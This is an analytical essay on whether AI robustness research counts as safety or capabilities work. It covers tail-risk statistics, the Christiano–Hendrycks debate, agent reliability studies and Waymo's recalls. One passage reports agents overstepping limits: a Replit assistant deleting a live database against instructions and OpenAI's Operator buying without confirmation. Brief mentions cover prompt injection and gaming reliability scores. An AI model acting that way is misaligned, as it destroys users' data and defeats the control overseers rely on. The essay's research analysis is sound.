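*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, though the report calls the data noisy. Meanwhile the worst cases became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, blaming false statements in AI search results for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, and families were bringing wrongful death suits. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the extremes. But larger worst cases are weak evidence of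 a heavy tail, because recorded incidents roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, and the largest of 400 losses will usually exceed the largest of 100 even when the tail is thin.

A better reason to expect heavy tails is that many companies depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a shared model fails, every insured company that uses it has a claim at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a failure each year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will fail in a year, and the chance of 30 or more failing is below one in a million. If all 1,000 rely on one model with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 companies fail together in one year out of a hundred.

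Henderson and colleagues come closest to a measurement, though their data cover cyber incidents in general. From insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024, they extracted more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They used the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, as a stand-in for economic loss. An event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74. An index that low implies an infinite theoretical average, although the real average must be finite because the number of organisations is limited.

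A Pareto tail fitted the data acceptably, but so did a lognormal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed by the definition above but has a tail that falls off faster. The choice between them greatly affects estimates for events larger than any on record. Using the Pareto tail, Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate across resampled data is 621 years. The first premise is therefore plausible for AI, especially where systems share a model or a network, but nobody has measured α for AI failures.

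### Whether liability and reputation already reward work on the tail

Companies do have reasons to care about serious failures. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% in a year. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. A supplier with a record of few disasters should therefore win customers.

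In anaesthesia, such pressure helped reduce even the worst outcomes. Malpractice insurers and US anaesthesiologists pooled their claims and worked out better practices, and the insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. But insurers had clear liability and a steady supply of claims to learn from, and AI developers often have neither.

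Liability also doesn't cover the part of a loss that exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, where a lower α means a heavier tail, and the company can pay up to the size of loss that only a fraction q of failures exceed. Other people then bear a share q^(1−1/α)/α of the expected harm. If q is 1%, that share is about 39% when α = 1.2 and 1.5% when α = 3. The company would pay for only a sixth of the harm from its worst 1% of failures in the first case, and two-thirds in the second. With a heavier tail, a larger share of the benefit of preventing those failures therefore goes to other people.

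Insurance could restore some of the incentive by charging careless companies more, but at present it mostly does not. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that neither mention nor price it, and that many insurers were responding by excluding AI altogether. They also expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. Many of these researchers work in insurance and would gain from a larger market, but reporting that insurers are excluding AI does little to promote one.

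Taleb adds that people who prevent a rare disaster may get no credit for it. He imagines a legislator who makes airlines install locked, bulletproof cockpit doors the day before September 11, 2001. The attacks never happen, so the public sees only an expensive nuisance and may vote the legislator out. A safety team whose work prevents an AI catastrophe could have the same trouble justifying its budget.

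The second premise therefore holds best for disasters that are unprecedented or cause more damage than the responsible company could pay for. It is much weaker for costly failures of a familiar kind. For example, a company that has lost a lawsuit because its chatbot invented a policy already knows, without hearing it from outside researchers, that it should prevent this.

### Training for the unforeseen and limiting the damage

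Stress tests can help with known rare events. A simulated market with few buyers would probably have shown that a selling program with no price limit was dangerous. Events that nobody has thought of are harder to prepare for, because nobody can simulate them. Researchers hope that a system exposed to many strange situations will learn to handle unfamiliar ones in general. Taleb's example of the Maginot Line suggests how this can fail. France fortified the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler's army went around it. Redwood's classifier may have had a similar weakness if, as Ziegler suspected, it mainly learned to recognise the contractors' attacks.

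Some apparent black swans may come from people misjudging a world that hasn't changed. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies environments whose rules stay fixed. It defines one type of black swan as an event that has a small chance of happening but that people treat as impossible, and whose outcome they think is better than it is. For example, suppose someone can choose between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 12 but loses 10,000 one time in a thousand. The gamble is worth about 2 on average. Anyone who rounds the small chance down to zero will value it at 12 and take it, and will eventually lose 10,000 even though the odds never changed.

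Lee and colleagues prove that distortions of this kind change no decisions when there is only one step, or when the world has only two possible states. With three states and two steps, misjudging the probabilities can be enough to make the wrong choice look best. Their real-world example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. They argue that only investors' perception changed, because the US government's measure of how much loss the bank could endure stayed at 11.7%. But a bank that relies on short-term borrowing depends on what lenders think of it, so the change in perception was also a change in the bank's environment. Lee and colleagues present their view as a challenge to the standard one, but Taleb also attributes black swans to people's limited or distorted knowledge.

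If misjudgement causes black swans, more training with the same mistaken estimates will not help, as Jin and Lee (2025) point out in *Position*. They also call black swans inevitable in complex AI systems, but the mathematics does not support that claim. It shows that someone could hold a mistaken picture of the world that leads to catastrophe, not that every developer does.

Jin and Lee want systems to keep learning from small, recoverable failures in simulations or limited trials. They distinguish robustness (stable performance under known or bounded disturbances) from resilience (recovering afterwards) and antifragility (Taleb's word for improving as a result of shocks). Someone still has to think of the shocks, but Jin and Lee do not expect this approach to replace ordinary safeguards.

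The alternative is to limit the damage without predicting its cause. The exchange's safeguard in 2010 did this by halting trading when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes the circuit breakers that regulators then introduced, which pause trading in a security after an extreme price move. In the Pareto example with α = 1.2, capping every loss at the level that only 1% of failures exceed would remove 39% of the total loss without preventing any failures. Henderson and colleagues note that something similar happened without a planned safeguard during the NotPetya cyberattack, when companies that had heard about other victims switched off their own computers.

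A pause also has limits. Many individual shares kept falling while the futures recovered, and a system that runs a hospital ventilator cannot simply stop. Still, Taleb recommends robustness to errors over better prediction, and much of that robustness can come from safeguards outside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues classify detectors that trigger a fail-safe as monitoring, which is a separate part of their agenda. The harder an event is to foresee, the more the tail-risk argument supports work on such safeguards alongside robustness training.

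### Whose losses make it safety research

Heavy tails can make work on rare failures valuable without making it safety research. A bank that trains its trading system to avoid a rare billion-dollar loss is protecting its shareholders, and few people would call that AI safety if only they stood to lose. But the failure might also spread to other banks and to people who never chose to rely on the system. The bank has less reason to pay to prevent that harm, and preventing it is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by safety. The fourth premise therefore depends on who would bear the losses, and their distribution doesn't show this.

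## The argument that reliability mainly makes AI more capable and deployable

A bank whose trading system stops making billion-dollar mistakes can trust it with more money and fewer supervisors. Critics of robustness research think that this extra use of AI is the main result of the work. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Unreliability keeps people from using AI for many purposes.
2. Robustness research makes AI reliable enough for those purposes.
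3. Wider use brings in money, which speeds up AI development.
4. Research that speeds up AI development in this way should not count as safety research.

The argument will worry only people who think faster development is dangerous, for example because it leaves less time to learn to control more powerful systems.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of the commercial part of this argument. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he writes that technology companies have plenty of incentive to work on robustness because they need it to roll out AI products. He scored research areas on how much they help prevent disasters comparable to human extinction. Robustness to inputs unlike the training data got 1 out of 10, while interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, got 8. He also scored how neglected robustness was, giving it 5 out of 10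 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicting 1 for 2030. He calls all these scores entirely subjective.

However, Critch does not conclude that robustness falls outside safety. He defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks, including the risks of self-driving cars. By that definition, robustness research can be safety research and still do little to prevent extinction.

### The exchange between Christiano and Hendrycks

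Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, debated the argument in early 2023 in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, a January post on the forum LessWrong. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in the interview that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other.

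Christiano disagreed in part. He worries most about AI systems that try to cause harm, and for those he cares about how safe a system is at a given level of ability. Weak systems were never going to kill everyone, so getting to strong ones sooner doesn't help. But he agreed that much safety work also makes AI more useful, and named robustness and RLHF as examples. He thought avoiding such work would be a bad idea because it would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays in adoption.

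Hendrycks answered that researchers can often avoid the trade-off. He wrote that most work on adversarial robustness has no effect on general capabilities, and neither does work on detecting backdoors or anomalies. The underlying goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he does not trust people to judge that balance project by project, because they are uncertain about the effects, face competition, and have motives to believe that their own work helps. He wants them to aim to affect general capabilities as little as possible, and to measure that effect.

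Hendrycks cited InstructGPT, a language model that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, as a warning. He argued that this work sped up ChatGPT's arrival considerably, which pushed Google to compete and drew billions of dollars into AI development.

Christiano replied that the unreliability of machine learning is "a major blocker to many applications". Any robustness work that improves systems in practice therefore makes products more valuable, and in that sense has capabilities externalities. He said the same of work on honesty, since confident false statements were keeping companies such as Google from deploying their models.

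He didn't accept the lesson about ChatGPT. He thought the excitement came from OpenAI releasing it free to anyone, and that critics should object to the hype instead of the research that made the product viable. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research with almost no publicity.

Altman's account supports Christiano on this point. He told the interviewer that developers had had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the launch, and that he had expected one of them to build something like ChatGPT. But this history is also a small problem for Christiano, because if a free chat window could have that effect with a ten-month-old model, making AI easier to use or trust may bring in a great deal of money without adding any new ability.

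In his last reply, Hendrycks distinguished general capability from commercial value. He conceded that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, which could bring dangerous AI closer, but he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He added that anyone who counted every such effect would also have to stop discussing AI risk in public, because that discussion may attract investors.

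For image recognition, he used ImageNet accuracy as the main measure of general capability because it correlates with performance on so many other tasks. He wrote that adversarial robustness research lowers that accuracy. If it ever became the best way to raise accuracy, he argued, many capabilities researchers would enter the field, and safety researchers should then move to other work. He would classify work as safety research based on experimental results, and reclassify it when the results changed.

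Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capability". *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes what a system can do from how well people can use it to get what they want. Suppose a bank's chatbot can no longer be tricked into revealing account details. It can't do anything new, but the bank can now put it online. Hendrycks would not count this as a gain in capability, but it is the kind of gain Christiano was talking about. In that broader sense, nearly all successful safety work adds capability, because avoiding disasters is almost always part of what people want from their systems.

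Hendrycks's narrower sense is easier to measure, at least for images, but it is harder to apply to language models. His list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, along with reasoning and planning. A model that ignores an attacker's hidden text and finishes the user's task is arguably better at carrying out instructions, so the same improvement could count as a gain in both robustness and general capabilities.

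### Putting a price on acceleration

Christiano proposed to replace the dispute over labels with a calculation. If a project produces S units of safety progress and A units of acceleration, its value is

S − X·A

where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. He thinks of a unit, for safety or for capabilities, as progress that takes a similar amount of labour to achieve.

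His example compares a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration with another that produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration. If one unit of acceleration cancels X units of safety, the mixed project is worth 10 − X and the pure one is worth 1, so the mixed project is better if X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, the mixed project still does more good than harm, but the pure project does more good. If X is above 10, the mixed project does net harm.

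A rule of minimising capabilities externalities selects the pure project whatever X is. If X is 2, that could be a serious mistake, because the mixed project would be worth eight times as much. Hendrycks defends the rule as a policy for people who are likely to misjudge the numbers, and a team that badly wants to build something can usually persuade itself that X is low. The value lost by following the rule therefore has to be weighed against the harm such errors would do.

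Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends heavily on computing power.

Suppose some dangerous level of AI is ten years away. Progress that is 1% faster would bring it forward by about 36 days, and 3% by about three and a half months. On Christiano's figures, the world would lose at most 36 days in exchange for ten years of work by a tenth of the field. That is a good trade unless the work is nearly worthless or those days are extraordinarily valuable.

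The weak point is the estimate, which Christiano called a rough argument to be checked against the facts of each case. It is based on the number of researchers, whereas the deployability argument is about revenue. A small team might remove the one fault that keeps banks from buying a product, and the developer could spend the proceeds on computing power. The team's share of all researchers would then be a poor measure of its effect. But revenue takes time to produce progress, because someone still has to build the data centres and train the staff.

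Another commenter objected that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, and pointed to Christiano's early work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter less than spending money on larger models. He thought that if safety-minded people had sped up AI, it was mostly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which they had deliberately pursued as a capabilities advance. His figure of less than 1% therefore covers only side effects. He was more sympathetic to objections against building bigger models early to study them, because this accelerates AI more and researchers can usually do the same safety work later, when models of that size exist anyway.

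*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* responds to a similar claim in another of Christiano's posts, that incidental progress from safety research is a small part of the total. It argues that the harm from such progress is much greater than it looks, even when others would soon have done the same work, and that a merely plausible case for advancing AI is not enough. In effect, it demands a high X and strong evidence before anyone accepts a positive A. Christiano had complained that he had seen no reasonable calculation from people who stress externalities.

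### How far unreliability still holds AI back

Models have improved greatly since that exchange, so unreliability may no longer be much of an obstacle. Google researchers tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

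The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The fall from about 97% to 86% could happen without any hidden weakness. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Errors compound much more over long jobs. Suppose an automated job has 50 steps, and one uncorrected error ruins it. At 97% accuracy per step, the job succeeds 22% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. A gain of less than three points in accuracy turns a system that could not run unsupervised into one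 that a company might well use. Robustness researchers who find such gains could affect deployment far more than one would expect from a benchmark score.

The exam does not measure how often users encounter such errors. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so hard cases are overrepresented. Kelly and colleagues assert, without measuring it, that organisations can automate critical tasks only when they are highly confident that a model will not fail. Google launched the exam with a public hackathon on reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The launch fits Critch's view that companies have their own reasons to find these faults.

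AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, give a more direct test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

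To separate consistency from accuracy, they gave each task a score of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over all tasks. Imagine an agent that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 1. Another agent that has an 80% chance of success at every task has the same accuracy, but a consistency of only 0.36. An airline could learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. With the second, it would have to check everything.

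Over 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is good evidence that unreliability remains a problem, although Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one way of running agents on each.

The study is weaker evidence that robustness research would solve the problem. Most models already coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Many still had trouble with rewordings, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription", which is a robustness failure. But when an agent gives different results for identical requests, unusual input is not the cause. Agents were also poor at telling their successes from their failures on the general tasks. The study included no attackers, so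 it cannot show how much deployment depends on resistance to prompt injection.

Hendrycks counts calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as a safety goal. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and they suspect that developers trained for it deliberately. This complicates Hendrycks's position because companies seem to have found at least one of his safety goals worth pursuing themselves.

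Unreliability is less likely to prevent people from using AI when someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Yet coding assistants have spread widely despite their errors, because programmers can review the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable where its output takes effect without a human check.

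Some companies also deploy agents before they are ready. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. More robust versions of these systems would have prevented damage in existing uses, a benefit the deployability argument leaves out.

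Total harm equals the number of uses times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. If robustness research halves the failure rate, total harm falls unless use at least doubles or people start giving the system more dangerous jobs. In the insurance report on AI agents described earlier, incidents per use fell but total incidents rose because use grew so fast. Nobody has shown how much of that growth came from better reliability and how much from new abilities, lower prices or publicity.

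The average harm could well rise as agents take over unsupervised work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods for testing and improving reliability, describes heavy-tailed severity, where a few failures do far more harm than the rest, as common among agents. An airline's assistant that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve can do little damage. If greater reliability persuades the airline to let the assistant issue refunds alone, its rare failures matter more.

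### When a safeguard permits a release

The deployability argument is clearest when a company holds back a product for safety reasons. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* reports two such cases. Altman said that OpenAI would release GPT-4 once it was confident it could do so safely, and would hold on to its technology for much longer than people would like. The interviewer said that Google had told its employees that its own system was too imperfect to launch and could harm the company's reputation. Such statements are easy to make, and Google's reason was at least partly commercial. But if a company means them, a safeguard that satisfies it brings the launch forward.

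The model has the same abilities before and after the safeguard is ready, so the safeguard adds no general capability by Hendrycks's definition, though it adds a lot if capability is measured by commercial value. Its effect on harm depends on what the company would have done without it.

Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm if a company released it without a safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent 90 of them. Suppose also that the company would certainly release the model with the safeguard, but would release it without the safeguard with probability r. Expected harm is then 10 with the safeguard and 100r without it, so the safeguard reduces expected harm whenever r is above 10%. If r is 50%, expected harm falls from 50 to 10. If the company is very cautious and r is 2%, expected harm rises from 2 to 10, and only the model's benefits can justify the safeguard.

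The calculation leaves out harm from a model the company keeps for its own use, and any acceleration funded by the sales. It also assumes that the safeguard works as well as the company believes. If the safeguard prevents no harm but the company releases the model because of it, expected harm rises from 100r to 100. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that developers could game reliability scores or use them to justify releasing an agent too early. They note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that deployment decisions can change with the choice of test tasks and judge, which gives a company in a hurry some room to pick a favourable test.

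Hendrycks thinks that people exaggerate the problem of false security. He points out that almost any protective measure could make someone careless, and that safety engineers in other industries do not give up their measures for that reason. His reply is persuasive for safeguards with a measurable effect, but much less so for those that mainly produce a reassuring score.

Work on a safeguard can speed up AI development and still be safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without drawing arbitrary distinctions between them. Better brakes let railways run heavier and faster trains, and people still call brakes safety equipment. An opponent of railways might still have refused to pay for better brakes. Similarly, someone who sets X above 10 should turn down Christiano's mixed project, but needn't deny that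 it is safety research.

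## Rare situations in automated driving

A driverless taxi that strays into a closed freeway lane endangers road workers, and its operator may lose permission to use freeways. The same fix addresses both problems, which makes automated driving the hardest case in which to separate preventing harm from making a product deployable.

When a self-driving car encounters an unusual stop sign, it has to recognise the sign and decide whether to obey it. The car can infer a half-hidden sign from a visible corner or from the layout of the junction, but it also has to understand that a sign on a shirt, or one that a traffic officer holds upside down, isn't an instruction. More photographs of stop signs would help mainly with the half-hidden sign. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even petabytes of driving data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) had not made models robust to rare road situations.

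### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in many US cities, and regulators' files now record what still goes wrong. Most of the recent files concern Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each report counts as a recall, even if the fix is only a software update.

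Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Engineers traced the fault in October and corrected all 3,067 recalled cars in November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

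Incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further cases in Austin from January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review in November whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

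In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, in which Waymo used maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was possible.

Freeway construction zones have been harder to handle. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones, or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips.

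*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

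Two other cases resemble the officer with the upside-down sign. On November 6 a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because the officer obviously didn't want drivers to speed past. In the other case, a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly obstructed the officer, and the car had a collision. Waymo finished updating its software for such intersections on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

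In several of these cases, the car had the information it needed but made a bad decision. It did so after detecting the flood and after stopping for the bus, so better recognition of unusual objects would not have been enough.

### How many miles would prove safety

The obvious way to find out whether such cars are safe is to drive them a long way and count the deaths. Suppose deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

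e^(−λn)

A tester who has seen none can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

NHTSA estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). To show that a driverless fleet does no worse, its operator would need about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million) without a death.

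Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would have needed about 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

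The required distance has barely changed, but fleets have grown much larger. Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national average for 2025. One death, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement from 273 million miles to about 431 million. The requirement also rises as the national death rate falls. NHTSA estimated a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and matching that would require 303 million death-free miles.

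Showing that the cars' death rate is at most half the average would take even more driving, about 545 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure the rate to within 20%.

The formula also assumes that the driving software never changes. Waymo's total grew by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace one version of the software would need about 16 months to cover 273 million miles. The school-bus fault appeared with a single release, and the miles driven by earlier versions did not reveal it. Failures are also not independent when every car runs the same software. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day. Because failures can cluster this way, a long record without incidents is less reassuring than the formula implies.

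### Comparisons with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers can be detected sooner. Waymo counts its cars' crashes in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault, and compares the total with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, it found 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

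The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but this figure is based on far fewer events. Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction through March, with 47 fewer such crashes than expected, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. Chance could produce a count of three even if the underlying average were one or eight. Before allowing for any error in the human benchmark, a rough 95% range for the true reduction is therefore 82% to 99%, and even 82% would be a great improvement.

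The company did this analysis itself, but other research also supports the result. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's research has passed peer review and included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The advantage has held as the distance covered has grown almost fivefold.

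These comparisons still reveal little about rare disasters. Waymo has described its human benchmark as covering surface streets, so the benchmark would not include the freeways where the construction-zone failures occurred. Crash totals would omit those failures anyway, because a car that passes a road crew at high speed without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash.

The most severe events may also be too rare to have happened yet. If a software fault caused one crash per billion miles, and each crash killed 20 people, perhaps the passengers of a bus, the fault would add two deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the US average. Yet there would be a 76% chance of driving 270 million miles without such a crash. Waymo calls crash counts retrospective validation and uses a separate method to decide whether its software is ready.

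### How developers work on rare cases

Developers cannot wait for every rare event to happen on the road, so they combine several methods, only some of which improve the car's driving.

| Method | What developers do | Does it improve the driving model? |
|---|---|---|
| Mining of rare cases | Search the fleet's recordings for situations like a known failure | Yes, if they train on what they find |
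| Simulation | Recreate a scene and vary it, for example by moving the cones or hiding the officer | Yes, if they train on the results; otherwise it only tests the model |
| Remote help | Let a person advise a car that is stuck or unsure | Not directly, though the advice can become training data |
| Restricted operation | Keep cars off certain roads, or off the road in certain weather | No |

Simulation can produce thousands of versions of a scene that a fleet might encounter once a year. Car companies were already using simulation when Hendrycks and colleagues recommended it for this reason. But a team that has never heard of a police traffic break is unlikely to simulate one.

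Remote help has a different limitation, because a car has to detect that it is in trouble before it can request advice. Some of the cars in the construction zones may not have detected that they were in one. An operator can partly compensate by monitoring the cars from outside. In June, Waymo added measures to identify planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

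Restrictions work quickly and don't require anyone to understand the fault. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo limited where its cars could go. Restrictions are also the only method on the list that clearly improves safety but reduces sales in the short run, because every road closed to the fleet means fewer trips to sell. Over a longer period they also help the business, because a company can open in places its software can handle while engineers work on the rest.

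### Four tests of one repair

The June 2026 repair for construction zones is specific enough to assess with the four tests set out at the start. The new software recognised the zones better, ranked them higher among competing hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one.

Waymo's safety board ordered the recall, and the company also wanted to resume its freeway service. Engineers pursuing either safety or the return of that service would have written much the same software, so the researchers' motive does not determine whether this work is safety or capabilities research.

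The repair counts as safety research under Ngo's worst-case test. It addressed 13 recorded intrusions in a fleet of 3,871 cars. Slowing down on suspicion also delays passengers slightly whenever the suspicion is wrong, so the repair probably gave up some average performance to avoid a rare disaster.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would compare the gain in safety with the gain in general capabilities. The gain in capabilities is probably close to zero, since recognising traffic cones does not help a system to reason or write. The gain in safety is uncertain, because nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped without the number of incidents per freeway mile before and after June. The 11 incidents that autumn show that it didn't help enough. On this test the repair counts as safety research, though it may not have worked very well.

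Judged by commercial value, Waymo's software for keeping cars out of construction zones counts as capabilities work because it restores sales. Waymo resumed freeway trips on June 25, nine days after it began installing the software and four days before the last car received it. But the same test would count the flood recall as safety work, because keeping cars off roads that may flood reduces sales. This is an odd result, since both measures are meant to keep cars out of places where they could kill someone.

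### A missing capability or narrow applied work

One argument that Ren and colleagues collected is that robustness was exactly the capability self-driving cars lacked. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving supports this. Waymo's cars can keep to a lane at full speed, but the state will not readmit them until the company proves that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo has lost freeway service in all five areas that had it because of a small number of unusual situations.

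Unsolved rare cases have limited where driverless cars may go and how fast the service can spread, but they haven't prevented a large business. According to eWeek, Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, well before it had dealt with the failures described above. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless service.

Other people would call this narrow applied work, which Ngo counts as neither alignment nor capabilities. The repairs in the recall reports fit that description, since they concern closure signs, school buses and flooded roads, and part of the work was changing maps. Such repairs could speed up general AI only indirectly, through methods that other developers can borrow or through money that Alphabet earns from rides and spends on other models. Better ways to find rare failures in huge collections of recordings, for example, could well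 be useful elsewhere. But these links to general AI are much weaker than the link between robustness and the taxi service, where the commercial effect is obvious. Critics who worry about general AI therefore have little reason to object to such repairs.

### Where general-purpose models differ

That conclusion does not automatically apply to language models. Making a driving system more robust improves only its driving, but making a general-purpose model more reliable at following instructions may improve its work on thousands of tasks. The link to general AI, which is indirect for driving, could then be direct.

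The safety evidence does not carry over well either. Driving has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and a human record to compare with, but a model that writes software in one conversation and gives medical advice in the next has no equivalent of either. A million harmless conversations would also provide little evidence about attacks, because the 3/n bound covers only situations that arise in ordinary use. Cars have this problem to a lesser degree, since most of what they meet on the road is not trying to make them fail. Hogan, for example, asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

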